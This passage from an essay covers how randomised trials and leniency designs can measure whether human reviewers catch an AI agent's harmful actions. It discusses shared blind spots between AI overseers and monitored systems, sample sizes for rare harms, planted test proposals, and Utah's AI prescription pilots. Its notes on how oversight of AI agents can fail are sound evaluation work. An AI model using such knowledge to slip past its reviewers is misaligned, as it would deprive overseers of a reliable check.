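A company with randomly assigned reviewers could measure whether they complement its AI agent. If the strict reviewers had chosen their additional 400 blocks at random, the share of harmful actions among them would have been about the same as among all the agent's proposals, which was at most 3.5%. It was 15%, so these reviewers were noticing something that the agent had missed.

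That still wouldn't show that the reviewers have to be human. The company could add a second AI to the reviewers' rota and set it to block 600 of every 10,000 actions, as the strict reviewers do. If it let through 120 harmful actions and the strict reviewers let through 90, the people would be better at catching the agent's mistakes. This could happen because, as Xu and colleagues warn, an AI overseer may have the same blind spots as the system it monitors. If the second AI let through 60, the company would have a reason to use it for routine review, and could test whether people catch any of those 60.

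### When an AI changes more than the decision

Exclusion may also fail when an AI replaces a person. Borrowers might feel less obliged to repay a lender if no person has trusted them with the loan. Or they might be more careful about repaying if the AI clearly explains what a missed payment would cost.

The speed of a decision can also affect outcomes. Suppose the strict officer takes three days to approve 600 applicants, and 60 of them, who would all have repaid, borrow elsewhere in the meantime. An AI approves the same 600 in minutes, and they all accept. Both sets of approvals lead to 60 defaults, but the AI's lead to 540 repaid loans and the officer's to 480.

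The lender would gain 60 good loans by switching to the AI, so the comparison is fair for deciding whether to replace the officer. But the comparison isn't evidence that the AI judges borrowers better, and the lender might gain just as much by hiring more officers. To separate the effect of judgement from the effect of speed, the lender could randomise who decides and, independently, how soon applicants hear the result. It could randomise explanations in the same way.

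The same problem affects systems that only give advice. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that accurate predictions often fail to improve people's lives because introducing a system changes how an organisation works. They mention a trial in which caseworkers were given a tool for choosing job programmes for the unemployed and largely ignored its suggestions. A test on past cases would not have revealed this.

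Decisions in one case may start to affect other cases only when an AI takes over most of the work. Fraudsters have little reason to study a system that decides 5% of a lender's applications, but much more once it decides them all. They can then try thousands of versions of a false application until one succeeds, then reuse it. A small trial would therefore overstate how well the AI performs after a full launch. Randomising whole branches or regions would reveal more of this effect, though fraudsters can move between them.

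Leniency methods are also hard to apply to open-ended decisions. They need a decision with two possible answers, but an agent may write a legal argument, plan a treatment or change a computer program. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and that people who review only the final output miss errors.

A trial can still assign whole tasks to people or agents and compare the results without classifying every step. To use a leniency design, a company has to create a point where a reviewer says yes or no, such as before the agent sends a payment. The estimate then covers only the harm that reviewers could have stopped at that point. If the agent misread a contract ten steps earlier, the reviewer may miss the error because the payment looks reasonable.

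### Shared errors and new versions

If a lender employs 100 officers, their individual mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a single AI would make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose every decision-maker, human or AI, has a 1% chance of a blind spot that affects all their cases. On average, 1% of the lender's cases would be affected whether it used the officers or the AI. With 100 independent officers handling equal caseloads, the standard deviation of that share is about one percentage point. With a single AI it is about ten points, because either every case is affected or none is.

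A randomised trial can measure the AI's average performance on the kinds of cases that arrive during the trial, but not how it will handle conditions that didn't occur. If an AI misreads a tax form introduced in January, even a very large trial the previous autumn would have missed the problem, and the lender might make thousands of bad loans before anyone noticed. Some officers might misread the form as well, but others would probably catch the error. It would therefore be useful to keep a few human decision-makers in the rota after the trial, since a sudden gap between their results and the AI's would provide a warning.

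The trial's result also applies only to the version tested, and developers may release several new versions a year. A lender that updates the AI during the trial should record which version decided each case, but splitting the data between versions makes each estimate less precise.

An AI can decide old cases again, so the lender can reuse the trial's results when it updates the AI. Suppose the old version approved 800 of 1,000 applications in the trial, and 95 of those borrowers defaulted. The new version makes the same decision on 980 of the 1,000 applications. It refuses ten of the old version's borrowers, four of whom defaulted, and approves ten people whom the old version refused. Whether those ten would have defaulted is unknown, so the new version's total would be between 91 and 101 defaults.

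This shortcut assumes that the version change affects outcomes only through the decisions. It also becomes less useful as versions accumulate. If each of five successive updates replaced a different ten borrowers, the range for the fifth version would be about 50 defaults wide, and the lender would need a new trial. For an agent that takes many steps, a small early change can lead to an entirely different series of actions, so the company may learn very little about a new version from old records.

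### How many cases does a rare harm require?

Defaults and missed court dates are common enough to count, but the worst mistakes may be very rare. If a harm occurs independently with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 cases. A company that has seen no such harm in 30,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

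Comparing two rare rates takes many more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, if no harm occurs | 30,000 |
| Detect an increase from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 in each group |
| Detect a fall from 1 to 0.5 in 10,000 | 471,000 in each group |

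The last row applies if strict reviewers prevent half of the harm that lenient reviewers let through. At one minute per action, each group would need about 7,800 hours to review its share, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay for this much review, but few hospitals or courts handle that many comparable cases. If a shared error makes the harms cluster, these numbers are too low.

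A company could instead measure more frequent warning signs, such as near misses, if it has good reason to think they lead to the serious harm. It could also plant harmful proposals among the real ones and see how many the reviewers block. If they block 300 of 400 planted proposals, the catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about four points. The software cancels any planted action that a reviewer approves, so nobody gets hurt. But the result applies to real harms only if the planted proposals are as hard to spot as real harmful ones and the reviewers can't tell they are being tested.

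Neither method helps much with harms that take years to appear. By the time the company has the results, it may have replaced the AI several times, so it would learn about a version it no longer uses.

### What random assignment would add in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

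ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a program with three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the final stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. To advance, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must give written approval.

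The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not miss any "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. These are sensible precautions for a low-risk drug, and the same page lists gathering evidence as the main reason for such pilots. But the test for advancing mostly measures agreement, not whether patients' skin improves as much as it would have with a physician's prescription. The test is also imprecise at first, since agreement on 95 of the first 100 prescriptions would be consistent with a long-run rate from about 89% to 98%.

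Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, had a similar gap. About three months after it began, an update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures were planned for later phases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. This standard is fairer than a fixed percentage because physicians also disagree with each other, but it still measures only agreement.

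Comparing Nolla's stages would be a misleading way to measure the effect of physician approval, because the stages happen at different times. The first 100 patients may differ from later ones, and the company may improve the AI between stages. The state could avoid this problem by keeping prior approval for a random half of the patients in the second stage. Apart from chance, any difference in side effects or recovery between the two halves would then be due to prior approval.

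The state could also randomise suitable patients between the AI and a physician who uses the same app. Nolla's patients already scan their faces when they apply, so they could scan them again after 12 weeks, and dermatologists could rate the pictures without knowing who had prescribed. Every patient who returned would have an outcome, including those refused a prescription, so there would be no selective labels. If 60% of the physicians' patients improved, a trial with 250 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points.

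A leniency study of the physicians who review the AI's prescriptions would need a much larger pilot. Suppose strict reviewers blocked 8% of prescriptions and lenient ones 3%. If each group reviewed 125 patients, the comparison would depend on only about six patients whose prescriptions strict reviewers would block and lenient ones would allow.

Random assignment wouldn't reliably reveal rare harms either. Even if none of the first 600 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 200. Utah can reasonably accept that uncertainty for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm. If it used the same stages for a riskier drug, a reaction that harmed one patient in 300 would have about a 13% chance of not appearing before the state began reviewing only a sample.
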